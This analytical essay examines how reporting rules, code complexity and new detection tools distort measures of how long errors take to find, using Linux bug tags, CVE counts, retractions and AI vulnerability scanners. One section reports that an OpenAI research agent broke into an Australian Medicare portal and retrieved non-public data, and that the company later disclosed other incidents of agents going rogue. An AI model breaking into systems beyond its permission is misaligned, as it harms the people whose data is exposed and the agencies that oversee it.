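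Developers did not have to undo or repair merged changes more often. This is encouraging, but it covers only errors that surfaced by April 2026. The share of changes written by AI rose most steeply after November 2025, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old.

Open-source projects offer some evidence in the other direction. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people. Most differences were small. Agents' changes were no more likely than people's to introduce bugs, and in some comparisons they were less likely to. But developers mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, and the agents had been available for a year at most, so the comparison misses bugs that take years to surface.

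The strongest evidence that AI adds complexity concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adoption raised code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to understand, by about 42%, and the number of warnings from an automated code checker by about 30%.

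It is plausible that errors take longer to find in larger and more complex changes, but none of these three studies measured how long errors took to find.

### When to adjust for complexity

Suppose latency rises at a company that has started using AI agents, and its code has also become more complex. An analyst might compare only errors in code of similar complexity, to see whether checking has changed. Whether this comparison is right depends on where the complexity came from.

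Complexity that would have arisen even without AI is a confounder, and the analyst should adjust for it to avoid mistaking its effect for an effect of AI. Suppose a maker of network equipment adopts AI agents in the same year that it starts supporting a new generation of hardware. The hardware needs intricate timing code whoever writes it, so errors would take longer to find even if people had written every line.

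Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, found that Linux kernel commits that introduced a vulnerability added a median of 56 lines, while the fixes added 4. They inspected 23 large commits that had introduced vulnerabilities, 20 of them picked at random, and found that nearly all were new features, drivers or reorganisations of existing code. One added an entire file system of more than 24,000 lines, well over a decade before AI coding agents existed. Most of the 23 were careful work that people had reviewed.

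Complexity that comes from using AI is different, because it is part of how delegation could weaken checking. Suppose an agent writes 600 lines for a task that a programmer would have finished in 100, and the reviewer loses track of the logic and misses an error. If the analyst adjusts for size by comparing this change only with other 600-line changes, the reviewer will seem to be doing as well as ever, and the analyst will miss the effect of delegation.

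For example, suppose people find 60% of errors in simple changes within a year and 30% of those in complex ones. If 80% of errors are in simple changes, the overall one-year detection rate is 54%. If that share later falls to 40%, the rate drops to 42%, though neither kind of change has become harder to check. Adjusting for complexity would remove the 12-point drop. That is appropriate if new hardware made the code more complex, but if the agents did, the adjustment would hide their effect on detection.

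When He, Miller and colleagues held codebase size constant in a second analysis, Cursor's effect on warnings disappeared and its effect on complexity shrank from 42% to 9%. They concluded that much of the increase in warnings came from Cursor helping developers write more code. The adjusted figures are more useful for judging the quality of each line, but the unadjusted figures better reflect the burden on reviewers, who still have to deal with all the extra code.

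The two analyses don't measure exactly how much adjustment removes, because the first already adjusted for lines of code and the second also controlled for the previous month's complexity or warnings.

The definition of erosion of checking can cause the same problem. It refers to errors "of a given kind", and an analyst could treat errors in complex code as a different kind from the same errors in simple code. AI could then make all code harder to check without this counting as erosion. It is better to define the kind by the mistake itself, so that a missing limit on the size of an input is the same kind of error in 100 lines of code as in 600.

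Analysts can adjust for how difficult a task was before work began and leave out the complexity of the finished code. He, Miller and colleagues similarly matched their comparison projects on activity in the months before adoption.

Some complexity is hard to classify as caused by AI or independent of it. The company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied grew its codebase from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, and some happened because AI made it cheaper to build new features. If a company takes on a more ambitious product because agents can write it, the added complexity is a consequence of AI, even if the agents write the code as simply as anyone could.

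## What do changes in reporting rules do to the figure?

Latency can also change because an organisation changes what it records, even if the artifacts and the people checking them stay the same. The direction depends on the rule and on whether the analyst groups errors by the year people found them or the year people made them.

| Rule change | Average by year found or reported | Average by year made |
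|---|---|---|
| Recording begins on a certain date | Starts low and rises for years if older errors have no earlier date to carry | Too high for errors made before that date |
| Wider definition of error | Rises if the newly counted errors surface slowly, falls if they surface quickly | The same |
| Order to look back at old cases | Rises, then drops back | Rises for old cohorts |
| Disclosure deadline | Falls if measured to the report, unchanged if measured to discovery | The same |

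An order to review old projects can temporarily raise average latency. Suppose a team finds 100 errors a year, with an average latency of one year. One year, a review turns up 25 more errors, which had gone unnoticed for six years on average. That year's average is (100 × 1 + 25 × 6) / 125, or two years. Average latency has doubled, although the team is finding more errors and still finds the usual ones as quickly as before. When the review ends, the average goes back to one year.

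A reporting deadline normally shortens the time to report, but it can lengthen the average delay at first. If the deadline also covers errors that the organisation had known about for years without reporting, those errors enter the record all at once, with long delays.

### Linux started tagging bugs in 2013

In Qu's Linux data, developers found 0% of the bugs introduced in 2010 within a year, compared with 69% of those introduced in 2022. The 0% comes entirely from a change in how developers write up their fixes, although Qu calls the apparent improvement "real progress" and credits better testing tools and more reviewers.

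Developers who fix a Linux bug are now expected to add a "Fixes" tag naming the change that introduced the bug. Qu's script looks for tags in the present form, the first of which Corbet traces to October 2013, during work on release 3.12. By then, even a bug introduced on the last day of 2010 was about two years and nine months old. Developers may have found thousands of 2010 bugs within weeks, but none of those could enter the data.

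The counts in *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release*, which accompanies Corbet's article, confirm this. They contain no tagged fixes before release 3.12, two in 3.12, 104 in the next release and 2,112 in release 6.0 in 2022. The five releases that span 2010 have between 119 and 258 recorded bugs each, all fixed in 3.12 or later, while the releases of 2018 have between 1,206 and 1,377 each. It is much more likely that the record misses most of the 2010 bugs than that programmers made so few.

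The average latency of 9.9 years for 2010 bugs has the same cause. A bug from the middle of 2010 can be in Qu's data only if somebody fixed it between October 2013 and January 2026, so its latency must be between 3.3 and 15.5 years. The midpoint is 9.4 years, so almost any steady rate of fixes would have produced an average close to Qu's.

Tagging also spread slowly, which distorts the figures for the years after 2013. Suppose developers find 60 of every 100 bugs within a year and the other 40 later. If they tag 30% of the early fixes and, once the habit has spread, 80% of the later ones, the record will contain 18 quick fixes and 32 slow ones. The one-year detection rate will appear to be 36% when it is really 60%. Qu's figure rises from 31% for 2014 to 54% for 2018, and this effect must explain part of the increase. It also affects the later rise to 69%, because tags per release grew from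 between about 1,050 and 1,200 in 2018 to between 1,900 and 2,100 in 2022. Corbet thinks it "almost certainly true" that developers became more disciplined about tagging.

The 69% will also fall as people find more bugs from 2022, because Qu can only divide by the bugs found so far. If developers eventually find another 3,000 beyond the 11,090 in her data, the rate will drop to 54%, the present figure for 2018. It is normal for many Linux bugs to be found late. In 2022, fixes seemed to outnumber new bugs from release 5.1 onwards. When Corbet (2025) repeated the count in *Development statistics for 6.17*, less than three years later, that point had moved to release 5.8.

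The archive's start in April 2005 has the opposite effect and shortens recorded latencies, because all older bugs carry the date of its first commit. Developers had traced 355 fixes to that commit by December 2022 and 657 by September 2025. In under three years, they thus fixed about 300 bugs that were at least 17 years old, and the record understates the latency of each by up to 14 years.

### Different rules in different parts of Linux

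Tagging rules also differ between the teams that maintain parts of Linux. In *Fixes tags in networking*, a comment on Corbet's 2025 article, the developer error27 (2025), who claims to have invented the tag, recalls that the networking team made it compulsory before others did. Networking therefore probably accounts for a disproportionate share of the tagged fixes from the mid-2010s, when no bug in the archive could be much more than ten years old. This would lower its average for all years and could partly explain the unusually wide gap between that average (2.9 years) and the 2025 figure (5.2 years).

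error27 mentions a second difference, which concerns bugs found before a change reaches the main version of Linux. Many teams now fold the fix into the original change, so that neither the bug nor the fix appears in the history. The networking team keeps them separate. Folding removes the bugs that people found fastest. If a team finds 30 of every 100 bugs within days and the other 70 after three years on average, its average latency is 2.1 years. Once it starts folding, the average is 3.0 years, although its developers are checking exactly as they did before.

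error27 had not measured either effect. If folding matters as much as this suggests, comparisons between teams are unfair to those that fold, and networking's bugs may be even slower to surface, relative to the rest of Linux, than Qu's figures imply.

Some developers also tag fixes for problems that hardly count as errors. A maintainer who commented on Corbet's 2022 article tags even spelling corrections, and another reader noted that many tagged bugs never bother users. The average therefore depends partly on which fixes each maintainer chooses to tag.

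### A wider definition of vulnerability

The Linux project changed another rule on February 13, 2024, when it began numbering its own vulnerabilities in CVE, the public catalogue. Linux developers had long treated security flaws as ordinary bugs that needed no special label. Przymus and colleagues describe how a team of three or four senior engineers now reviews every change that enters a stable release and votes on whether to give it a number. The team's guidance covers "anything that fixes a weakness or an unexpected result". The project soon issued about ten times as many numbers as various bodies had issued for Linux before.

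The wider definition probably lowers average latency, because ordinary Linux bugs surface faster than the vulnerabilities that people used to catalogue. The older kind had an average lifetime of roughly five years in Kees Cook's records, while the bugs fixed in 2025 averaged 2.8 years. If nine of every ten newly numbered flaws resemble ordinary bugs and one resembles the older kind, the average will be 3.0 years. A security manager who saw the average fall from five years to three after 2024 could wrongly conclude that reviewers had become much better.

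Latency would rise instead if an analyst measured it to the date of the catalogue entry. The team sometimes assigns numbers retroactively, and publication can lag behind the fix. A flaw introduced in 2015 and fixed in 2021 might receive a number in 2024, giving it a latency of nine years instead of six. Przymus and colleagues consider the catalogue's dates unreliable for this reason and take theirs from the code's history, where they could date both introduction and fix in 73% of cases.

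### Retractions record when editors acted

In scientific publishing, the usual figure for detection latency ends at the retraction. The publisher Springer Nature points out in *Research Integrity* that retraction "is always an editorial decision".

Retraction Watch, a website that reports on retractions, describes a 2009 paper in *Genes & Development* whose authors retracted it in June 2025, twelve years after critics flagged its images. Retraction came about 16 years after publication, but discovery took only about four. In another case, a critic using the name Claire Francis reported a duplicated image in a 1998 *Nature* paper to the journal in 2016. *Nature* published a formal expression of concern in June 2025. Discovery took 18 years and the editors' response took almost nine more, but averages of retraction times exclude the paper because the journal has not retracted it.

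The delay between the discovery of an error and the retraction varies so much that the time to retraction is a poor guide to how quickly readers notice errors. Springer Nature, for example, began withdrawing a machine-learning textbook only two weeks after Retraction Watch reported that it cited works that did not exist.

One example is Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthesiologist. According to Steen and colleagues, critics pointed out in 2000 that his results were suspiciously uniform, but journals had still not retracted his papers when the team collected its data in May 2012.

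### Did journals become faster?

Steen and colleagues found that time to retraction fell from 49.8 months for older papers to 23.8 for newer ones. Right truncation could explain much of the fall, since journals may still retract many of the newer papers. Palmer reported in *Retractions Occurring More Quickly* that Daniele Fanelli, who studies scientific misconduct, called the fall "very good news" at the time.

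Steen and colleagues' data also reflect rule changes that widened journals' grounds for retraction. The earliest paper in the data retracted for plagiarism dates from 1979, and the earliest retracted for duplicate publication from 1990. Journals took an average of 46.8 months to retract papers for misconduct such as fabricated data, but 26.0 months for plagiarism and 26.6 for duplicate publication. Adding the quicker categories lowers the overall average even if editors' speed on each kind of case doesn't change.

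After an investigation exposes one fraudulent paper, institutions often re-examine the author's earlier work, which raises the average time to retraction. Papers by authors with more than five retractions took an average of 52.4 months to retract, compared with 28.0 months for papers by other authors. The mix of papers retracted each year therefore depends on which investigations finished that year.

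*Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* (Fanelli, 2013) argued that retractions had grown mostly because journals had become more willing to retract. Many more journals were retracting papers, but the number of retractions per retracting journal had not increased. Allegations to the US Office of Research Integrity had also risen, with no rise in how often it found misconduct. If Fanelli is right, many journals' records of errors began only when they started retracting papers, much as the Linux record began with the tag. A journal's first retraction may therefore be of a paper published decades earlier.

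*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) covers 46,087 retractions and shows that publishers retract papers at very different rates and speeds. Elsevier retracted about 4 of every 10,000 papers and Hindawi 320, and the median time to retraction ranged from weeks to years. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computing society, has had a digital library since 1997 but made its first retraction in 2020. It describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", and one incident accounts for 98.3% of its 354 retractions. ACM also keeps removed papers in an archive closed to the public, so outsiders cannot tell what it found or when. Because publishers differ, any change in each one's share of retractions will change the average time to retraction.

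### Retractions since 2023

A larger and more recent sample gives almost the same average time to retraction as the one from 2012. Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, examined 25,480 retracted articles, twelve times as many as Steen and colleagues, and found a mean of 1,045 days, or about 34 months, compared with 33 months in the earlier study. The median in the newer sample was only 640 days, because a few very old cases raise the mean. One journal retracted a paper 81 years after publishing it, which contradicts the assumption in Steen and colleagues' forecasting model that journals would retract every faulty paper within 17 years.

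Joëts and Mignon also plot the average delay by year of publication and suggest that its decline may reflect better retraction practices. Their plot has the same weakness as the 2013 comparison, because the data end in 2023 and a paper published in 2021 cannot have a recorded delay of three years or more. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, the median delay changed little, at 21 months for 2000–2009, 16 for 2010–2019 and 17 for 2020–2023, but the first period contains only 18 papers.

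The number of retractions has varied considerably in recent years. In *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens*, Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025) counted more than 14,000 retraction notices in 2023, more than 9,000 in 2024 and more than 5,000 in the first eight months of 2025. The database RetractBASE recorded 18.5% fewer notices in 2025 than in 2024, with the caveat that some may still be missing.

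Publishers often retract papers in large batches. The 2023 peak came largely from Hindawi. Bradford writes in *Rising Retraction Rates* that Hindawi withdrew thousands of papers from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research. RetractBASE shows that the Elsevier journal *Heliyon* went from 24 notices in 2024 to 612 in 2025. A batch can raise or lower the average time to retraction. The Joachim Boldt papers that journals withdrew in 2011 raised it because they were old. The 2023 batch probably lowered it, since many of the papers were recent. Zhou and colleagues found that journals have retracted nearly 12,000 papers published in 2022.

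Springer Nature publishes figures on how many of its retractions concern older papers:

| Year of retraction | Retractions | Older papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,923 | 1,797 published before January 2023 | 61.5% |
| 2025 | 1,462 | 833 published before January 2024 | 57% |

Springer Nature attributes the retractions of older papers to its "commitment to cleaning up the academic record", but a publisher with no special clean-up programme would also find that somewhat more than half of its retractions concerned papers this old. The cut-off falls between 12 and 24 months before each retraction, or about 18 months on average, and in Steen and colleagues' data about half of all retractions came more than 20 months after publication. The number of older papers retracted also fell by more than half between the two years, so these figures give little reason to think that Springer Nature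 is going further back through its publications.

### Deadlines for AI incidents

Laws on AI incidents mostly limit the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit. The EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems 15 days for most serious incidents, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

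The reporting deadline in each law runs from when the company learns of the incident, so a company that takes a year to notice an incident and a day to report it has complied. The laws should shorten the time from incident to report, but they don't directly push companies to discover incidents sooner. They could lengthen the time to discovery slightly if a company delays deciding that something counts as an incident.

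A breach in 2026 shows the difference. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages tabled in parliament, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) provides the last date.

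| Event | Date in Australia | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the breach internally | August 12 at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | September 10 | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | September 11 | 84 |
| The prime minister makes the breach public | September 24 | 97 |

Detection latency was therefore at most 54 days. The other 29 days before the email were a delay in disclosure, and the email then sat for a day and a half in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) dates the breach to June 18, probably because of the time difference, and so counts 84 days to the email.

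Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A 15-day limit running from August 12 would have expired on August 27, two weeks before the email. It would have cut the time to report from 83 days to 69, but the time to discovery would still have been 54 days. SB 53 would probably not have applied anyway, because its definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk.

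OpenAI found the Medicare breach when it reviewed what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after a July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Without the review, the breach might have stayed hidden much longer, and the average detection latency for known incidents would have been lower because it left the breach out.

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes these disclosures as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. In mid-October, the company disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data, according to *OpenAI discloses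 four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

The framework affects these incidents the same way the 2013 tag affected Linux bugs from 2010. Because reports began in mid-September, any June incident that appears in them has a delay of at least eleven weeks. Incidents from late 2026 can appear within days, so a chart of reporting delay by month of incident will probably show a sharp drop, whether or not OpenAI has become better at noticing what its agents do.

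OpenAI rated two of the incidents disclosed in October "critical", and according to Fortune the company "did not discover or disclose them until months later". It matters whether discovery or disclosure took most of that time, because slow discovery would suggest weak monitoring, while slow disclosure would suggest a decision by managers.

### Testing for a rule change

An analyst who suspects a rule change can first look for a jump in the figure on the date the change took effect. A new rule can change the figure overnight, whereas checking usually gets worse gradually, as workloads grow and people lose skills. The number of recorded errors often jumps at the same time, as it did when Linux took over its vulnerability numbering.

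A new reporting rule can change the figure without causing a jump, because people can adopt it slowly. Linux developers took years to make tagging routine, so the effect on latency looks like a steady trend. Comparing groups that adopted the rule at different times can help show whether it caused the change. If networking's figures shifted when networking began to require tags, and those of other parts of Linux shifted when they did the same, the rule is the likely cause. When a company introduces a new reporting rule and a new AI coding agent in the same quarter, a jump could come from either.

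Recording discovery and report dates separately is more reliable. If the time from introduction to discovery is stable and only the time from discovery to report has grown, checking has not deteriorated. For retracted papers, the date of the first public criticism can stand in for the discovery date, and RetractBASE links retracted papers to comments on PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published research. The first comment gives only the latest possible discovery date, since somebody may have noticed the problem earlier and kept quiet. Discovery dates are similarly uncertain for companies' own incidents, and companies have a reason to give a late date when a legal deadline depends on it. A timestamped log entry or internal message is better evidence than a date that managers supply afterwards.

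The third option is to classify the errors from one period under both the old rule and the new one. Suppose the average latency of numbered Linux flaws is 5.0 years in the last year of the old rule and 3.0 years in the first year of the new one. Analysts pick out the second year's flaws that would have received a number under the old rule and find that they average 5.6 years. The wider definition has lowered the figure by 2.6 years and hidden a rise of 0.6 years among comparable flaws. That rise could have any of the other causes, including weaker checking.

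Double classification needs records detailed enough to apply both rules. Applying a narrow old definition to a broad new record is fairly easy, but the reverse often fails because nobody logged the errors that the old rule excluded. Linux has better records for this than most, since its code history from before the tags survives. An analyst could apply Alexopoulos and colleagues' dating method to fixes from before and after 2013 and check the results against the tags where they exist. Because the method is unreliable for single bugs, it would be more useful for comparing averages than for correcting the one-year detection rate of 2010.

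## How can better detection tools lengthen the average?

A new detection tool can raise average latency in the same way as an order to review old projects. It finds errors that had gone unnoticed for years, and the full age of each one counts toward the average. The rise can be large and last for years, even though errors have become easier to find.

### A worked example

Suppose programmers make 110 errors a year. Of these, 100 are easy to find, with a hazard of 2 a year, and 10 are hard, with a hazard of 0.05. An easy error stays hidden for six months on average and a hard one for 20 years. Once the system is old enough for discoveries to keep pace with new errors, people find 100 easy errors and 10 hard ones a year. The average latency is (100 × 0.5 + 10 × 20) / 110, or about 2.3 years.

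The undiscovered errors consist of 50 easy ones (100 / 2) and 200 hard ones (10 / 0.05), so hard errors make up 80% of those still hidden, compared with 9% of those that programmers make. The 250 hidden errors have a mean age of 16.1 years, seven times the average latency of the errors people are finding.

A hazard of 0.05 is realistic for well-hidden flaws. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite an estimate that each year other people rediscover about 5.7% of the software flaws that their finders keep secret.

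Now suppose that at the end of one year a new tool scans the whole system and finds half the stock. Those 125 errors have a mean age of 16.1 years, and people had already found the usual 110 that year. The year's average is (110 × 2.3 + 125 × 16.1) / 235, or about 9.6 years. If the team then keeps using the tool, and it raises the hazard of the hard errors to 1 a year, the figures develop like this:

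| Year | Errors found | Average latency (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 110 | 2.3 |
| Year of the scan | 235 | 9.6 |
| 1 year later | 145 | 9.1 |
| 2 years later | 128 | 4.3 |
| 3 years later | 117 | 2.1 |
| 4 years later | 113 | 1.2 |
| Eventually | 110 | 0.55 |

No error ever became harder to find, and the one-year detection rate rose from 79% to 84%. But a manager who used the average to measure checking would think that checking had become four times worse and had taken three years to recover.

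The low average at the end can also mislead. Suppose reviewers start to rely on the tool and take twice as long to find the easy errors, so the hazard for those errors falls from 2 to 1. The average settles at 1.0 year, less than half its level before the tool arrived, but the one-year detection rate drops to 63%.

### When all errors are equally easy to find

A faster tool does not always bring a temporary surge of old errors. In another system, programmers also make 110 errors a year, but every error has the same hazard of 0.44. People again find 110 errors a year with an average latency of 2.3 years, and 250 again remain undiscovered, so a manager could not use the yearly figures to tell the two systems apart.

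However, if a scan finds half of this stock, the 125 errors it adds don't change the year's average. When the hazard is the same for all errors, the ones people find are a representative sample of the hidden ones, so both groups have the same mean age, 2.3 years.

A permanent improvement doesn't raise the average either, because the extra errors that people find in the first days have the same mix of ages as the ones they were already finding. If a tool doubles the hazard to 0.88, the average starts at 2.3 years, falls to 2.1 after a year and ends at 1.1.

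A surge needs a stock of errors that older methods mostly missed, but the tool doesn't have to improve detection of those errors more than others. In the system with easy and hard errors, a tool that doubled both hazards would raise the average from 2.3 years to about 3.4 within a year, because the easy errors would soon run low while the hard ones would still be found at almost twice the old rate.

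The spread of latencies gives some idea of how large a surge to expect. In an old system with a steady supply of errors, the mean age of the stock is:

mean age of hidden errors = (average latency / 2) × (1 + (standard deviation / average latency)²)

In an exponential distribution the standard deviation equals the average, so the stock's average age equals the average latency of the errors being found. In the first example the standard deviation is 8.2 years and the average is 2.3, which gives the stock an average age of 16.1 years. Ordinary Linux bugs are more like the first example. According to Qu, those fixed in 2025 had a mean latency of 2.8 years and a median of 1.0, whereas an exponential distribution with that mean would have a median of 1.9. The formula underestimates the stock's age if some errors are so well hidden that people have hardly ever found one, because those errors barely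 affect the measured spread.

### Why fuzzing left no visible surge

Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for this effect in Linux. Fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until something fails, came into wide use for open-source software around 2016. The researchers expected fuzzers to raise average latency briefly by uncovering some very old flaws, then lower it considerably by catching new flaws soon after their introduction. Because fuzzers mainly find memory-handling mistakes, the researchers compared the latency of memory flaws in Linux with that of all other flaws, using fixes from 2011 to 2020.

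They saw neither the surge nor the decline. The two kinds of flaw followed much the same trend throughout.

One explanation is that the surge had not finished. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined the five longest-lived flaws among those traced by hand to their origins. All five were memory flaws. Four were in Linux and had each lasted about 5,000 days, close to the longest latency then measurable from the Linux archive. Syzkaller, a kernel fuzzer, had found two of these four, both involving USB drivers. A researcher had already fuzzed the USB code and reported a batch of flaws in 2017. He reported another batch in 2019, and a different team then found still more with a different technique. Each improvement in fuzzing exposed flaws that the previous one had missed, so Alexopoulos and colleagues warn against treating any part of a complex system as "already fuzzed".

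A surge can last a long time if detection improves slowly. If a series of better fuzzers only tripled the hazard of the hard errors in the worked example, from 0.05 to 0.15, the average would jump from 2.3 years to 5.0 and take about eleven years to return to its old level. The study's data end four years after fuzzing became common, so it is not very surprising that they don't show the decline.

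The missing surge is harder to explain. The study included only flaws with a CVE number. Most of the more than 3,000 Linux bugs that syzkaller had found and developers had fixed never received one, sometimes because developers fixed them before the next release and sometimes because nobody knew whether they mattered for security. Leaving out the quickly fixed bugs also hides the decline, since they would have lowered the average. The comparison group is imperfect because some of the newer fuzzing tools also find timing errors, which the researchers counted among the other flaws.

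The distribution of latencies suggests a further reason. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that latencies were roughly exponential. If so, the undiscovered flaws that people could have found with the methods of the time were about as old, on average, as the flaws already found. Fuzzers that found the same sort of flaw faster would therefore have caused no surge in the average. This can't be the whole explanation, given the USB flaws, but finds like those may have been too few to move an average over hundreds of vulnerabilities.

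### The surge of 2026

AI systems that search code for flaws have since had a much more visible effect. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. The exact date depends on the count used. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 100,222 from the security firm VulnCheck that afternoon and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU the next morning. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

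Lbath and colleagues found that the catalogue gained 39,638 records between January and October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Monthly additions almost quadrupled within 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

Linux shows the same pattern. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes a graph by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman showing about 500 listed vulnerabilities per release from 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 from 7.0 onwards, and more than 1,500 for 7.2. The wider definition of a Linux vulnerability dates from February 2024, before release 6.9, so it can't explain a jump that began two years later.

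These figures count flaws but do not give their age. The best evidence on age comes from Lbath and colleagues, who counted flaws rated Critical or High in severity that had been in the code for at least ten years. Between July and October 2026, the monthly number of reports of such flaws was 6 to 11 times its 2025 level. The range covers the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases. Copy Fail, the Linux flaw from 2017 that a researcher found in 2026 with help from an AI scanner, narrowly misses the ten-year threshold.

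The increase of 6 to 11 times overstates the effect on average latency, because most of it followed the overall rise in records. The share of old flaws among records with a known age rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. If old flaws averaged 14 years and all others 2, an extra 8 points would add about one year to the average. That is still large compared with the earlier trend in 11 open-source projects, where the average had been growing by 43 days a year before 2020.

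These measurements also cover only some software. Lbath and colleagues know the flaw's age for most kernel records but for only 2% to 3% of the others. They also report a count above a threshold for flaws from all finders, not an age distribution of the flaws that AI found.

### How much of the surge is due to AI?

Few records name the tool behind a discovery. In 2025, 268 records credited an AI system. Between January and October 2026, 2,290 did, still under 3% of the total. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year. Josh Bressers of the same firm believes that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing", as Cornelißen reports. He can be right even though few records credit AI, because finders don't have to mention their tools.

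Several indirect signs support Bressers. Lbath and colleagues found that in 2026 software makers issued 2.8 times as many records for their own products as a year earlier, although that number had grown by at most 30% a year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties such as bug bounty programmes grew only by a factor of 1.6. The makers had always had access to their own code, so the most likely change is in their tools. The number of people and groups credited with a discovery also grew from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70% of the credits went to newcomers. More searchers would find more old flaws even with the tools of 2025, but it is hard to see why so many would have started at once without better tools.

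Firefox is the clearest case. LWN's *Firefox* (2026) quotes a post by the browser's developers announcing that version 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had made available only to selected partners. The developers explain that expert researchers find flaws that fuzzers can't, largely by reasoning through the source code, but that such experts are scarce. The model could do the same kind of reasoning. As in the worked example, years of searching by one method had left flaws that a different method could find.

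APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other causes that contributed to the number of records: the organisations that issue CVE numbers have been clearing backlogs, GitHub's security advisories have grown, and open-source projects that nobody had examined closely before are getting attention. Clearing a backlog raises latency only if an analyst measures to the date of the record, but a first close look at a neglected project raises it whichever end date the analyst uses.

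More old flaws will enter the figures that measure a flaw's lifetime up to its fix. By November 2026, outside developers had fixed 165 of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them directly, or about 5%. When they fix the others, each flaw's recorded lifetime will include the years it was hidden and the months it waited for a fix.

It is unclear how long the surge will last. Hendrix and Faler cite a November 9 report that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, saw signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked. Lbath and colleagues found no sign of exhaustion in the code they could date, but their data end in October. In the worked example, the number of errors found drops by 38% in the year after the scan, while the average falls only from 9.6 years to 9.1. Average latency could therefore stay high well after the surge in reports ends.

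### Is this old debt?

Kroah-Hartman regards the Linux figures as good news. When Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, charted kernel vulnerabilities with the 2026 total in red, Kroah-Hartman replied that red should mean "good" here because "we are fixing lots of old debt". He added that developers were not adding more buggy code, and cited the numbers on where each vulnerability was introduced. Corbet had reported this optimistic explanation in 2010.

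A participant in the thread asked whether those numbers put the code from before April 2005 in second place, behind a release that added support for NTFS, a Windows file system. If so, much of the debt would be over twenty years old. Kroah-Hartman answered that they did not, and that release 5.15 stood out. He also warned that historical comparisons are hard because the team had only really begun tracking vulnerabilities in 2024.

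In a separate thread, where he had posted his graph as gregkh, he also named 5.15 as the release that introduced the most vulnerabilities. It came out in late 2021, so its flaws were nearly five years old when developers fixed them in 2026. That is old enough to lengthen the average, though "old debt" might suggest much older code. Another of his readers agreed that AI was uncovering more flaws but wondered how many flaws programmers had introduced recently.

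Introduction counts alone can't show which release has the most flaws. They leave out flaws that haven't been found yet (right truncation), so they make the newest releases look better than they are, as Corbet warned in 2022. Release 7.0 could have twice as many flaws as 5.15 and still have a lower count.

Finding mostly old flaws also doesn't show whether programmers have started making more errors. Suppose that in the worked example programmers had made 20 hard errors a year, not 10, for the five years before the scan. The scan would find 122 hard errors, 64% of them more than five years old. Without the change, it would find 100, 78% of them that old. In both cases, a maintainer could truthfully say that most of the errors found were old.

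The dates when errors were introduced could reveal more if an analyst knew how the search was done. If a tool searches code of all ages equally well, the flaws it finds are a representative sample of those remaining. If errors were introduced at a steady rate, the number found should then decline slowly with each earlier year, and an excess from recent years would suggest that new errors had become more common. Public records don't show whether searchers covered old and new code equally, and they probably didn't, since a maintainer worried about a neglected driver will scan that driver first. Deletions also make the counts harder to interpret. TechSpot reports that in 2026 kernel maintainers removed a batch of old drivers and the entire ISDN subsystem, which supported an obsolete kind of telephone line, so any flaws still hidden there will never be counted.

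Kroah-Hartman is nonetheless right about part of the surge. Programmers and AI agents working in 2026 did not introduce a flaw that has been in the code since 2014. Reviewers missed each such flaw when they accepted the change, and later checks missed it every year since. An elite human researcher could have found every flaw the Firefox developers had seen from the model, so apparently too few experts had looked closely enough.

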